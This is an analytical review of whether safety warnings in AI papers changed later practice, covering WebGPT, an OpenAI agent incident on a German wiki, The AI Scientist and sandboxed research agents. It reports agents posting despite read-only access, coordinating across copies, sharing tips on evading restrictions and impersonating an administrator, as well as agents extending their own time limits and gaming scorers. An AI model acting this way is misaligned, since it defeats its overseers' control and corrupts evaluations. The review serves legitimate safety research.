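The studies also relied on what authors and developers reported, and none compared the access described in a paper with the access the model really had. Nor can they show whether disclosure has changed over time, because the checklists come from one year, the product index comes from one date, and the two reviews of papers combine several years without tracking changes.

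A direct audit of access wouldn't be especially difficult. Two people could take the 50 to 100 papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend and look for each of the ten items, first in the text and then in the code. For each item, they would record whether the text states the setting, only the code reveals it, or neither does. Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed their own scoring to take roughly an hour per paper, so even if twice as many items took twice as long, each person would need at most about 200 hours. The same method would work on system cards for company models, but when a card leaves something out, there is usually no public code to check.

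## Did OpenAI's 2021 warning about web access change what came later?

An audit can show what authors write about access but not whether anyone behaves differently afterwards, so it helps to follow a single warning over several years. In December 2021, OpenAI gave a language model live access to the web and published a discussion of the risks. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's own agents, whose access should have been read-only, wrote thousands of posts on somebody else's website.

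### What OpenAI built, and what it warned about

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to answer questions by looking things up on the web. The model received a text version of a web page and replied with one of a few commands: search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find or quote a passage, scroll, go back, or stop. The software ignored anything else the model wrote. In the main tests, the model could take at most 100 actions per question, and its only memory of earlier steps was a written summary.

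The team trained the model on about 6,000 records of people answering questions with the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between two answers, and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. In the best version, WebGPT wrote 64 answers and the second model picked one. People preferred the chosen answer to a human demonstrator's 56% of the time. The team also tried reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, but left it out of the main tests because it added little.

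Section 6.5 of the paper, on the risks of live web access, is three short paragraphs long. In its example, a model that can fill in forms edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. If the model happened to do this during training, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior, even if no human had demonstrated it.

Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low. The model could only send searches and follow existing links, so it could not edit anything directly. Citing a science-fiction novel, they noted that a more capable system might gain further powers, but WebGPT seemed far below that level. They warned that as models become more capable, researchers should face a higher "burden of proof of safety" before giving them web access, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests, which offer a model a chance to misbehave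 and alert the team if it does.

In its accompanying post, OpenAI was more direct about one danger, acknowledging that following existing links "can have side-effects". It thought the model was nowhere near able to exploit these dangerously, but said the risks would grow as models became more capable and that it was working on internal safeguards, which it did not describe.

The paper includes much of what a good record of access should contain. It lists every command the model could use and says that the model had live web access during both training and use. The warning in Section 6.5 is much less specific. It doesn't explain what would count as proof of safety, how capable a model would have to be before someone had to supply that proof, or who would judge it. It would therefore be hard to show later that OpenAI had broken its own rule.

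### Why can fetching a page change anything?

Read-only access relies on the convention that fetching a page, unlike submitting a form, leaves the site unchanged. Each site's programmers decide whether to follow it. Opening an unsubscribe link in an email may immediately change a mailing list, and some sites have put "log out" or "delete" behind ordinary links. Browsers used to load links in advance to save time, but largely stopped after this logged people out and deleted their files. A filter that lets an agent fetch pages but not submit forms therefore prevents changes only on sites that follow the convention.

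WebGPT had narrower access than an agent that can compose its own requests. A model that can only follow existing links may trigger an action that somebody else has prepared, but it can't easily write its own message to a site. An agent that can compose requests has many more options, although people might describe both kinds of access as "read-only".

### Did the paper set a good example?

AI safety researchers argued about WebGPT online in the months after its release. Its critics worried about what the project would encourage, though even they didn't think GPT-3 was dangerous with a browser.

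One critic described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and expected it mainly to lead more people to do the same. The critic thought such training rewards models for acting independently in a place where many of their actions have permanent effects, which makes supervision difficult. The description didn't quite fit the main WebGPT models, which didn't use reinforcement learning. But the team had tried it, and section 6.5 describes it as the likely way for bad behaviour to take hold.

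Another participant doubted that OpenAI had set the precedent, because Facebook's AI laboratory had published a language model with access to a search engine six months earlier. That model was much more limited. It wrote a query and received documents, but couldn't follow links. Companies also had commercial reasons to build assistants that could look things up. Web agents did become common, as the critic had predicted, but this doesn't show that WebGPT was the cause. A defender of the project conceded that its most plausible harm was attracting more people to the area because it was exciting.

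The two sides also disagreed about whether limiting web access improves safety. One of the paper's lead authors argued that more capable models need less access to cause harm, so only severe limits would make much difference, and those would make research much more expensive. The critic drew the opposite conclusion, that if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, limits should be stricter even if research becomes much more expensive. The critic added that milder limits might help earlier on by making it harder for a model to learn how to manipulate people.

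Another defender thought researchers should worry more about a model's capability than its access. On this view, a weaker model with a browser is safer than a stronger one that does the same work offline, because a model that is harmless only while confined would be catastrophic if it escaped. The defender also considered web access minor compared with the access AI systems would eventually have inside the companies developing them.

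The defender also thought that if a successor to WebGPT were caught gaming its training, the failure would do almost no direct harm and researchers would learn a lot. The critic found this reasonable, but wanted strong safeguards during such work and a clear statement that it should stop quite soon. Section 6.5 falls short of such a statement, because a rising burden of proof lets the work continue as long as somebody considers the burden met.

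The lead author hoped that careful assessment would set a good precedent and give institutions practice in weighing risks. He thought training models on tasks that require them to change things in the real world was a clearer line, and that researchers should be careful about crossing it. According to the defender, who had spoken to the team early on, the researchers were already wondering whether the risks were significant, and would probably have dropped the project if given a more convincing argument. If this sympathetic person's recollection is accurate, discussing the risk could have changed the research before publication.

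The critic also pointed out that many plans for controlling AI systems rely on stopping a model from carrying memories from one run to the next. A model with internet access can defeat such a plan by leaving information online, where later copies can find it.

### Did later web agents face a higher burden of proof?

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), Zheng and colleagues tested SeeAct, an agent that worked from screenshots and could click, type and choose from menus. They ran some tests on live websites and checked every action by hand. They described this demanding safeguard in the paper, so later teams could copy it.

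The checking also had a practical use. SeeAct was good at describing the next step but much worse at finding the right button, so the researchers needed people to convert its written plans into actions to measure what it could do. With that help, it completed 51.1% of the live tasks. The researchers could therefore have adopted the safeguard without reading section 6.5. They could not have checked by hand if they had been training thousands of agents at once.

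By January 2025 OpenAI had removed the main barrier that had kept WebGPT from editing Wikipedia, because its Operator agent used a real browser and could fill in forms. Operator's system card described several safeguards that replaced the barrier. The agent was supposed to ask for confirmation before important steps such as placing an order or sending an email, refuse some high-stakes tasks, and have its user watch while it worked on sensitive sites. A separate program checked web pages for malicious instructions. The July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, described similar confirmations and a command-line tool with limited network access.

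OpenAI required more safeguards for the released product as it gave its agents more access, though Operator still made an unauthorised purchase. These safeguards depended heavily on a user who was present and could say no, and there is no such user during training. The 2021 warning had explicitly covered training, when a model might learn that changing a website improves its score.

### The message board on a German wiki

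DseWiki, a German-language site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Most of the following dates come from Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), which draws on a report by the four researchers who discovered the activity.

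| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki's practice page |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices and deletes posts |
| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents respond to the deletions by making backup pages |
| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on another topic |
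| Late August | The researchers find the posts |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report, and Reuters its story |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

The agents reportedly had only read access to the internet (Business Today, 2026), but the wiki's software was so old that it accepted edits through the kind of request normally used to fetch a page. Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, these were allowed on the web, so they did not have to escape from a sandbox first.

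The agents were working on a test of web research, according to the German dpa-AFX news agency report *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. The test had several rounds, with a much shorter time limit from the second round on. Some agents received questions that others had already answered. They used the wiki to pass on answers and predict which questions might come next.

As well as posting about answers, agents exchanged advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. Some posed as one of the site's administrators under a nearly identical username. The real administrator couldn't delete posts as fast as the agents wrote them. Totals in news reports range from just over 15,000 edits to about 18,000 messages.

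After the Hugging Face attack, the researchers (Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen) started looking for signs of AI agents on the public internet. According to Willison, they asked Kimi K3, a commercially available model, what kinds of site an agent with read-only access might still be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis. OpenAI could have asked the same question before it started the test.

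There was good evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that about half of the usernames appeared to refer to the company, and that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

### When did OpenAI know?

Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the story appeared, but the company may have known much earlier. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found the posts and shut the agents down. If that happened on 22 June, somebody at the company knew more than ten weeks before the public did.

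The order of events is less certain than this suggests. Outlook Business, relaying Reuters, reports that the employees visited after the agents' activity. Staff who visited in June could have stopped the agents, but staff who visited much later may have been investigating something that had already ended. OpenAI's statement of 5 September did not settle the timing, because the company didn't mention when it had learned of the incident or what it had known.

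OpenAI did report the wiki incident to one authority, the European Commission, even though the incident fits the EU code's categories poorly. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but wouldn't say when, according to Nolan. Two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says that the company refused to answer.

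OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and disputed one outside expert's description of the activity as a hacking attempt. Before publication, it complained that neither Reuters nor the researchers would let it see the report. That is a fair reason for not commenting on the details that day, but it doesn't explain the earlier silence, since the company had its own information about what its agents had done. Larsen told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately. Later that month, the company published its disclosure framework.

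Within hours of the report's release, a German researcher was using the published data to look for other sites with the same odd usernames and phrases. Within days, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, a volunteer group had listed at least 14 websites with likely agent activity, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these sites had a handful of posts, and the volunteers couldn't trace most of them to any company. The original researchers added ten more sites to their report. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried many approaches and had been active before and after the period covered in the first version of the report.

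### Wikipedia, as predicted?

On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found edits on its sites that it attributed to OpenAI's agents. The edits resemble the example in section 6.5 but differ in the details. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), almost all were tests in practice areas, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few targeted the settings of a citation tool. Wikimedia believes the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other sites. If so, they weren't trying to create a source they could cite.

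A closer match is the case OpenAI published in September, in which a model uploaded its own file so that it would have a web page to cite. Nakano and colleagues had described essentially the same behaviour on a different website.

Wikimedia's findings also show that agents can cause trouble just by reading. The agents made millions of automated requests and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's search service. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, though the foundation didn't claim to have proved the link. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data. OpenAI thanked Wikimedia for its "detailed findings" and promised to work with it on the analysis, as Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) reports.

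Section 6.5 is about a single model that changes the web to improve its own answer. It doesn't mention copies of a model helping one another, which was the most striking feature of the wiki incident. The critic's argument about memory comes closer to describing that incident, because even if every agent had started with no memory of earlier runs, it could have read on DseWiki what other agents had learned.

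Nakano and colleagues had also expected reinforcement learning to strengthen such tricks, and that may have happened here. Willison suggests that the model could have learned during training which wiki to use, so that new agents could go straight to it. He presents this as a possibility for OpenAI to confirm, and no one has established how the agents found the site.

### What the incident means for the earlier argument

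The lead author was right that capable models need little access to cause trouble, but his conclusion that limits are hardly worth their drawbacks looks weaker. OpenAI could have given the agents stored copies of web pages or a fixed list of checked sites. Either would have kept them off DseWiki. Both have drawbacks for a test of web research, because stored pages go out of date and a short list makes searching too easy. But by choosing looser limits, OpenAI shifted some of the burden to a volunteer moderator in Germany, and probably to Wikimedia.

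The defender's argument about small failures is harder to assess. DseWiki was the kind of minor, early failure that researchers should have learned from, but such a failure is useful only if people running similar experiments hear about it in time. People outside OpenAI learned nothing from DseWiki until September because they didn't know about it. Inside the company, about three weeks passed between the end of the main activity on the wiki and the attack on Hugging Face, in which another group of agents also used a message board. That second group had started its board in May, so OpenAI would have had to connect the two quickly to prevent anything.

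WebGPT's lead author hoped to set a good precedent, and the SeeAct team behaved much as that author would have wanted. Nothing shows that they did so because of WebGPT.

### Did the warning make a difference?

OpenAI's researchers foresaw the general risk more than four years before the wiki incident occurred at the same company. OpenAI had even published the fact that following a link can change something, which is what made the incident possible. Willison thinks the sandbox relied on the "quite naïve" assumption that requests to fetch a page can't alter data, though he inferred this from the agents' messages and hadn't seen OpenAI's designs. If he is right, the company overlooked in 2026 something it had pointed out in 2021.

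The warning may still have had an effect. As Willison reconstructs it, OpenAI's filter blocked most requests that submit data, a restriction similar to WebGPT's, whose browser couldn't fill in forms. Without the earlier discussion, OpenAI might have given its agents unrestricted access, or had an incident like this in 2023. But any competent engineer might have blocked those requests without having heard of WebGPT. We can't observe what OpenAI would have done if it had never published section 6.5, so the sequence of events can't show whether the warning made a difference.

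The case is also a poor test of whether publishing a warning changes practice, because OpenAI's staff could have circulated the same three paragraphs in an internal memo. Better evidence would come from other laboratories that restricted web access after reading the paper. Those restrictions may have kept their agents from writing to a wiki, but no one would have published a report about an incident that didn't happen.

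The evidence is somewhat better on whether the burden of proof rose. The 2026 agents were far more capable than WebGPT and probably had wider access, since they could evidently write their own messages to a site. A higher burden should have meant tighter access or much more testing beforehand. OpenAI may have done that testing and still missed the problem. Its records could settle this if they showed who approved web access for the research test, whether anyone first tried writing to an outside site from inside the sandbox, and whether the tripwire tests proposed in 2021 were ever running.

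## Did safety warnings in papers on automated research change later systems?

OpenAI's 2021 warning about web access, in the WebGPT paper, concerned a harm that hadn't happened yet. In August 2024, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reported actual failures in a system that carried out machine-learning research by itself. The system had flooded a computer with copies of a program, used nearly a terabyte of storage and tried to extend its own time limits. The paper also gave a short list of practical precautions. Other teams have since built similar systems and described how they confine them, so an effect of this warning should be easier to find than in the case of WebGPT.

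### What went wrong in 2024

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, developed The AI Scientist with researchers from two universities. The system starts from a small working program written by a person, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. It proposes ideas, uses a coding assistant called Aider to edit the program to test them, runs the experiments and writes a paper, all for less than $15. When an experiment crashes or runs out of time, the system sends the error back to Aider, which can try up to four more times.

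Lu and colleagues admit that the software had "minimal direct sandboxing in the code". They describe four problems, and ordinary settings could have contained each of them:

- In one run the system wrote code that launched the system again, and the processes multiplied until a person stepped in. A cap on the number of processes would have stopped this.
- In another it saved a copy of the model being trained after every update. A storage limit would have stopped this long before it reached a terabyte.
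- When some experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to raise the limit instead of making the code faster. This can't work if the limit is somewhere the agent can't edit.
- It sometimes imported unfamiliar Python libraries. A fixed list of approved packages would have prevented that.

In its announcement, Sakana AI listed the system's habit of modifying and launching its own script among the "interesting and unexpected things" the system did to improve its chance of success. The harness treated a time-out as an error for Aider to fix, and a longer time limit removes that error, so the attempts to extend the limit may simply have been error fixes.

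Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing for anyone running the system, including containers, storage limits, and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. They also reported some benefits from the lack of guardrails. For example, they had forgotten to create an output folder for one set of experiments, and the system created the missing folder in every run that produced a paper. An agent can also create a folder inside a container, so this example is a weak argument against sandboxing.

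It is less clear how isolated the system was. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story and includes a first-person passage in which the researchers say they ran the code in a "controlled sandbox" with a two-hour limit. The two accounts could both be true if the team put the whole program in a container but the program did little to restrict the code it wrote. In that case, readers of the 2024 paper would conclude that they need a sandbox, but the later account would suggest that a sandbox isn't enough without limits on processes and storage.

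### Did the team follow its own advice?

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, April 2025) describes a successor built by largely the same team. The new system no longer needed a person to write the first program, and it tried several versions of an experiment in parallel. It ran each new script immediately in a Python interpreter and automatically downloaded datasets from Hugging Face. The agent therefore had more freedom than before, although all of this could have happened inside a well-designed container.

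The team took great care to protect reviewers and the scientific literature. They submitted three papers written by the system to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' consent and approval from a university ethics board. They made sure reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, and withdrew the one paper that scored well enough for acceptance. These steps didn't limit what the generated code could access.

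In March 2026, *Nature* published Lu, Lu and colleagues' *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), a combined account of both versions. Its main text mentions dangerous experiments as one of several ethical concerns and refers readers to the supplement. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) include the supplement in the team's own edition of the paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. They write that the current implementation "has minimal direct sandboxing" and then describe the same four problems, 19 months after the first paper.

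The authors' advice improved in the meantime, but the description of their own software barely changed. The new list adds a limit on processes, which was missing from the old one even though runaway processes were the first problem it described. It also drops the exception for Semantic Scholar, and the authors now "strongly" recommend sandboxing.

The team may have copied an old paragraph without updating it, or run the system inside an outer container and written the warning for other users. Or they may have added little isolation, in which case they saw the failures first-hand, published them, and still didn't build the precautions into the software. The code for both versions is public, so its history could show whether anyone added container settings and when. The supplement also doesn't attribute any of the four problems to the newer version, so readers can't tell whether that version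 behaved better or the team kept its old examples.

### How later systems confine their agents

*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system that ran studies with human participants. Its precautions closely match three of the four problems from 2024. The coding agent can choose a time limit, but only up to a fixed ceiling. The software enforces a hard limit on storage and checks the packages the code needs, along with their dependencies. The developers give stability, resource use and security as their reasons, which any engineer who leaves code running unattended has to consider. They may still have learned these precautions from The AI Scientist.

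They also confine installation to "isolated virtual environments". If these are the usual Python kind, they keep one project's packages separate from another's but don't stop code from reading files elsewhere on the machine or using the network. That makes them much weaker than the containers the 2024 paper recommended.

The research assistant in *MuninAI* (2026) has tighter limits. It runs Python code with no network connection, a fixed set of packages, and caps on memory, processes and time. The code can write to only one scratch folder. These restrictions apply from the first import, because importing a library runs some of its code. The harness decides which code needs a sandbox. The developers did not leave this decision to the model because its answer could vary from run to run, which would not suit a system built to be auditable, and because it has an incentive to choose the cheapest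 option.

Other teams let users choose the level of protection. *OpenAI4S* (2026), which presents an open-source research agent, calls its sandboxing "configurable". The agents in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) control laboratory equipment and have three modes. In safe mode, they can only read data and check the instruments' state. In unsafe mode, a person must approve each change. Dangerous mode approves every change automatically, and the developers intend it for simulations and well-understood experiments.

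*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives the fullest account of both safeguards and misbehaviour. In the table comparing these systems, a dash doesn't mean that a safeguard was missing or that the developers never mentioned it.

| System | Isolation | Network and credentials | Human approval | Reported misbehaviour | Stated reason for limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, Lu and colleagues | Minimal | Literature search and web access | Fully automated | Runaway processes, excessive storage, attempts to extend time limits, unfamiliar libraries | Its own failures, for the recommended limits |
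| The AI Scientist-v2, Yamada and colleagues | Scripts run at once in a Python interpreter | Literature search; automatic dataset downloads | None within a run; people chose among ideas and finished papers | – | – |
| *Closing the empirical loop* | Virtual environments; time and storage limits | Screening of model output for outside web addresses | Minimal oversight | – | Stability, resource use, security |
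| *OpenAI4S* | Configurable sandbox | Audited access to services on the host machine | Permission system | – | Biological and chemical risks, for part of the screening |
| Laboratory-instrument agents | Sandboxing by operating system and container | – | Three modes, from read-only to automatic approval | – | – |
| *MuninAI* | Sandbox with one writable folder and resource caps | No network for Python code | – | – | Auditability |
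| Infinity Machine, Ganesan | Fresh container or cloud sandbox for each agent | Network off by default; no credentials in the sandbox | By the operator, or replaced by machine checks in autonomous mode | Four cases of gaming a scorer | Containment that doesn't depend on the model cooperating; protected scoring |

The later systems are generally more restrictive than The AI Scientist was, as is Liu and colleagues' AutoResearchClaw, which turns off network access before its experiments start. But the last column never lists an earlier team's warning as a reason. The sample probably makes the field look more careful than it is, because teams that describe their safeguards are much easier to include than teams that don't.

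### What Infinity Machine borrowed, and from whom

Ganesan, an independent researcher, built Infinity Machine to work on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit for a quantum computer. In each attempt, an agent spends up to an hour in a new sandbox, writing and running its own search code. The system can also propose changes to its own prompts and tools. The agents can't write to the kernel, the part of the software that holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data and the budget.

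Agents have no network access during an ordinary search. In autonomous mode, where they also choose the problem and write the scoring program, they have access in two phases so that they can read catalogues and papers. Ganesan writes that agents cannot publish anything, but doesn't explain in the main text what would stop one from posting to a website in those two phases. OpenAI's wiki incident showed that agents may be able to post even when their access is meant only for reading.

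Agents gamed lenient scoring rules four times, usually within a single round of attempts. One task was to build the smallest transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that could add two ten-digit numbers. An agent got its official count down to one adjustable number by writing four others into the code as constants, which the scorer didn't count. In a search for planets, an agent noticed that the rules didn't limit two kinds of claim and submitted 279 of them. The sandboxes couldn't have prevented this, because the agents didn't need to leave them to exploit a bad rule. Ganesan fixed the rules, and credits hidden test data and tougher checks on the scorers with keeping the results trustworthy.

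In two of the four cases, the agents disclosed the trick in their own reports. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape a sandbox or read the hidden data, but admits that nobody systematically searched the logs for them.

The paper also helps trace influence, because Ganesan often names the source of a design choice. The separation between public and hidden scores came from AIDE², another self-improving research agent. The rule that an agent must not be able to edit anything that affects its own grade came from Weng's survey of harness engineering. Ganesan added the spending cap for each agent after a mistake of their own, when one agent cost $7.15 and pushed a $10 session to $13.88.

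Ganesan mentions The AI Scientist only under related work, as a system that automated the writing of papers. The 2025 paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents, had documented the system gaming its own tests. Ganesan adopted that system's method of choosing which earlier solution to build on, but mentions the gaming only to say that the new incidents fit the same pattern. Ganesan also knew that the developers of STOP, an earlier self-improving program, had checked for attempts to bypass the sandbox, but didn't repeat that check.

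Published work influenced Infinity Machine's safeguards. The two publications that Ganesan credits for them offered a design that another developer could use directly, rather than just a description of what might go wrong. This is one paper by one person, but it suggests that a warning may have more influence on later systems if it comes with a working container configuration.

### Why is it hard to credit the warning?

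The missing citations don't show that the 2024 warning had no effect, because a warning can influence people who never cite it. An engineer might hear about the runaway processes from a colleague and set a process limit without learning which paper the story came from. The missing citation is somewhat stronger evidence of no influence in Ganesan's case, because Ganesan credits other sources for similar choices.

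Convenience is one of several other plausible reasons for the better isolation. Containers were already available in 2024, when Lu and colleagues recommended them, but Ganesan needed only a laptop and a cloud account to give every agent a fresh sandbox. The campaign on the original fourteen problems cost about $180 in model use, so one person with a modest budget can afford this level of isolation. Teams that found sandboxing too much trouble in 2024 may find it easier now.

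Another possible explanation is fair scoring, since a team may restrict its agents only to keep them from cheating. Ganesan's hidden data and protected scorers mainly serve this purpose. Fair scoring is a weaker explanation for keeping credentials out of the sandbox and forbidding agents to publish.

Models also became much stronger. In 2024 Aider failed to implement a significant share of the ideas it was given, so a team might reasonably have worried more about broken code than about deliberate workarounds. Ganesan writes that hidden test data matters because the agents are "strong enough to game any scorer they can read". A developer who sees this happen can recognize the danger without having read about it in a paper.

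These causes can work together. A researcher might read the warning, do nothing because containers are a nuisance, and then add one two years later when a cloud company makes it easy. The warning would have been necessary for the change, but a study that covered only the first few months after publication would miss its effect.

### What evidence would separate the causes?

A citation next to a design choice would be good initial evidence that an earlier paper influenced it. For example, "We cap the number of processes because The AI Scientist relaunched itself" is much better evidence than a mention in a list of related systems. It isn't proof, because authors can make a decision on other grounds and add a respectable reason later.

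Dated code changes are harder to invent afterwards. Someone could search the public repositories of research agents for the first appearance of a container, storage limit or network rule, and read the developer's note explaining the change. If a limit already existed in July 2024, the paper published in August can't have caused it. If it appeared the day after one of the team's own agents filled a disk, that incident is the more likely cause.

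The same search could compare precautions that Lu and colleagues recommended with ones they left out. They recommended containers, internet restrictions and storage limits, but did not mention keeping credentials away from the agent. Easier tools and stronger models should have encouraged both kinds of precaution, so the warning would be a more convincing explanation if the recommended ones spread faster after August 2024, especially among teams that reused The AI Scientist's code. The comparison would need to account for effort, since a storage limit may take one line and handling credentials safely may take weeks.

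Interviews could fill some of the gaps if the questions aren't leading. Developers asked "Did The AI Scientist's warning influence you?" may say yes to be polite. It would be better to ask why they turned off network access and mention the paper only after they have given their own reasons. Their memories will have faded, so planning notes and messages from the week of the decision would be more reliable than what they say two years later.

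## Do impact statements and ethics reviews change how research is done?

It is hard to tell whether anyone acted on a single warning, such as the one in the WebGPT paper or the AI Scientist paper. Conferences have asked thousands of authors to write about possible harm and have let reviewers flag it, which gives researchers much more to count. The earliest studies mostly counted what authors wrote.

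### The first impact statements

NeurIPS made impact statements compulsory in 2020. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an anonymous online survey of 50 researchers about how they had dealt with the new rule. About three quarters of them had submitted a paper that year. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 83.8% had written it without help from outside the team. Over 75% of those who submitted believed that reviewers had ignored it.

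Some respondents valued the exercise because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." One respondent expected the statements to become a formality once authors could take "inspiration" from earlier papers, yet 92% said examples would have helped them. The 50 respondents were volunteers who may not represent the conference, and Abuhamad and Rheault didn't check whether they did.

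For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) took a random sample of 300 broader impact statements and sorted passages from them into themes. Authors discussed efficiency in 30% of the statements, bias or fairness in 24% and privacy in 19.3%. They mentioned who might be affected in 64.3%, but mentioned when in only 10.3%. Some recommended precautions, and 24% indicated who should act, such as the researchers themselves, companies, policymakers or whoever deployed the system.

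*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covered all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of authors effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times, though word counts are a crude measure of authors' willingness to discuss harm. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing its ethical risks, so the statement was based on real work, though OpenAI might have done the same work without the requirement.

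None of this shows whether anyone ran an experiment differently. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether the statements had changed research. They inferred from the wording that authors had probably written them near the end of their projects, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was at a late stage. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that in many ways the process encouraged authors to do as little as possible. The requirement lasted only one year, so nobody could study what authors would have done with more guidance and practice.

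Later studies of ethics text, including Jinnath and Zhao's work on the EMNLP checklists, have the same limitation. Hantke, Dralle and Mrowczynski (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, found that a growing number of papers at the four leading security conferences mentioned ethics between 2000 and 2024. They warn that this may not reflect a change in attitudes, because the conferences may have accepted more papers from fields that study people, where authors already wrote about ethics.

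### Following flagged papers to their next version

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, September 2026) came closer to measuring what researchers do. The study followed papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged for ethics review, and checked whether the authors had changed the research by the time they submitted or published it elsewhere. The team chose ICLR because the conference publishes every submission and review, including those of rejected papers.

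The team collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 flagged papers. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. The team concentrated on this group because the original reviewers no longer had any power over these papers. If authors kept a change after that, they had probably made it for a reason other than pleasing those reviewers.

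The next version of each paper was hard to find because authors often change the title, the abstract and even the author list. Nishi and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, and retrieved 6,618 candidates. They narrowed these to the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers, and kept the 446 pairs that were clearly from the same project. They then found the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and put each pair into one of five categories.

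| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical: different claims, limitations or discussion of harm | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, oversight or release | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1.1% |

The last three rows add up to 76 papers, or 17%, with a substantive change. Some of these authors obtained consent or ethics board approval. Others removed personal identifiers, added safety evaluations or changed how they released their data. In the other 83%, the authors changed only the writing or did nothing visible about the concern.

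The team could compare only the text of the two versions, so a research group that had ethics approval from the start but first mentioned it in the second version could appear to have obtained it because of the flag. In six of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues examined more closely, the practice in question was already in place. Authors may also improve a procedure without writing about it, and the comparison would miss those changes. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed.

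The study measures how often authors responded to a flag with a visible change in the research, whether or not the flag was justified. "No observable change" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the authors were at fault, because a reviewer can misread a paper or ask for a protection the paper already describes.

### Promises that disappeared after rejection

Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of those 25 cases. They chose the cases for variety: 11 with apparent changes to the research, six with existing practices and eight with no apparent change. The proportions therefore can't be applied to all 446 papers.

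Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length in their rebuttals, which they post while reviewers can still change their scores. Some conceded part of the point but left the concession out of the next version of the paper. For example, a team might promise to remove names from a dataset, be rejected, and submit the paper to another conference with the names still in it. The new reviewers wouldn't know about the promise and might not notice the problem. Nishi and colleagues call the pattern frequent but don't count how many concessions authors made or dropped.

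Authors have a strong incentive to be agreeable in a rebuttal. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), ICLR 2025 accepted 55.7% of the papers whose scores rose during the discussion and only 7.8% of those whose scores stayed the same. The rebuttals don't explain the whole gap, because the papers whose scores rose also started with higher scores, averaging 5.21 compared with 4.30.

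The ethical concern was often a minor part of the discussion. In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers raised it, while the others wrote about technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who emphasised ethics gave the paper a 6, while those who hadn't mentioned ethics gave it a 4 or 5. Authors revising that paper would naturally start with the concerns of the reviewers who gave lower scores.

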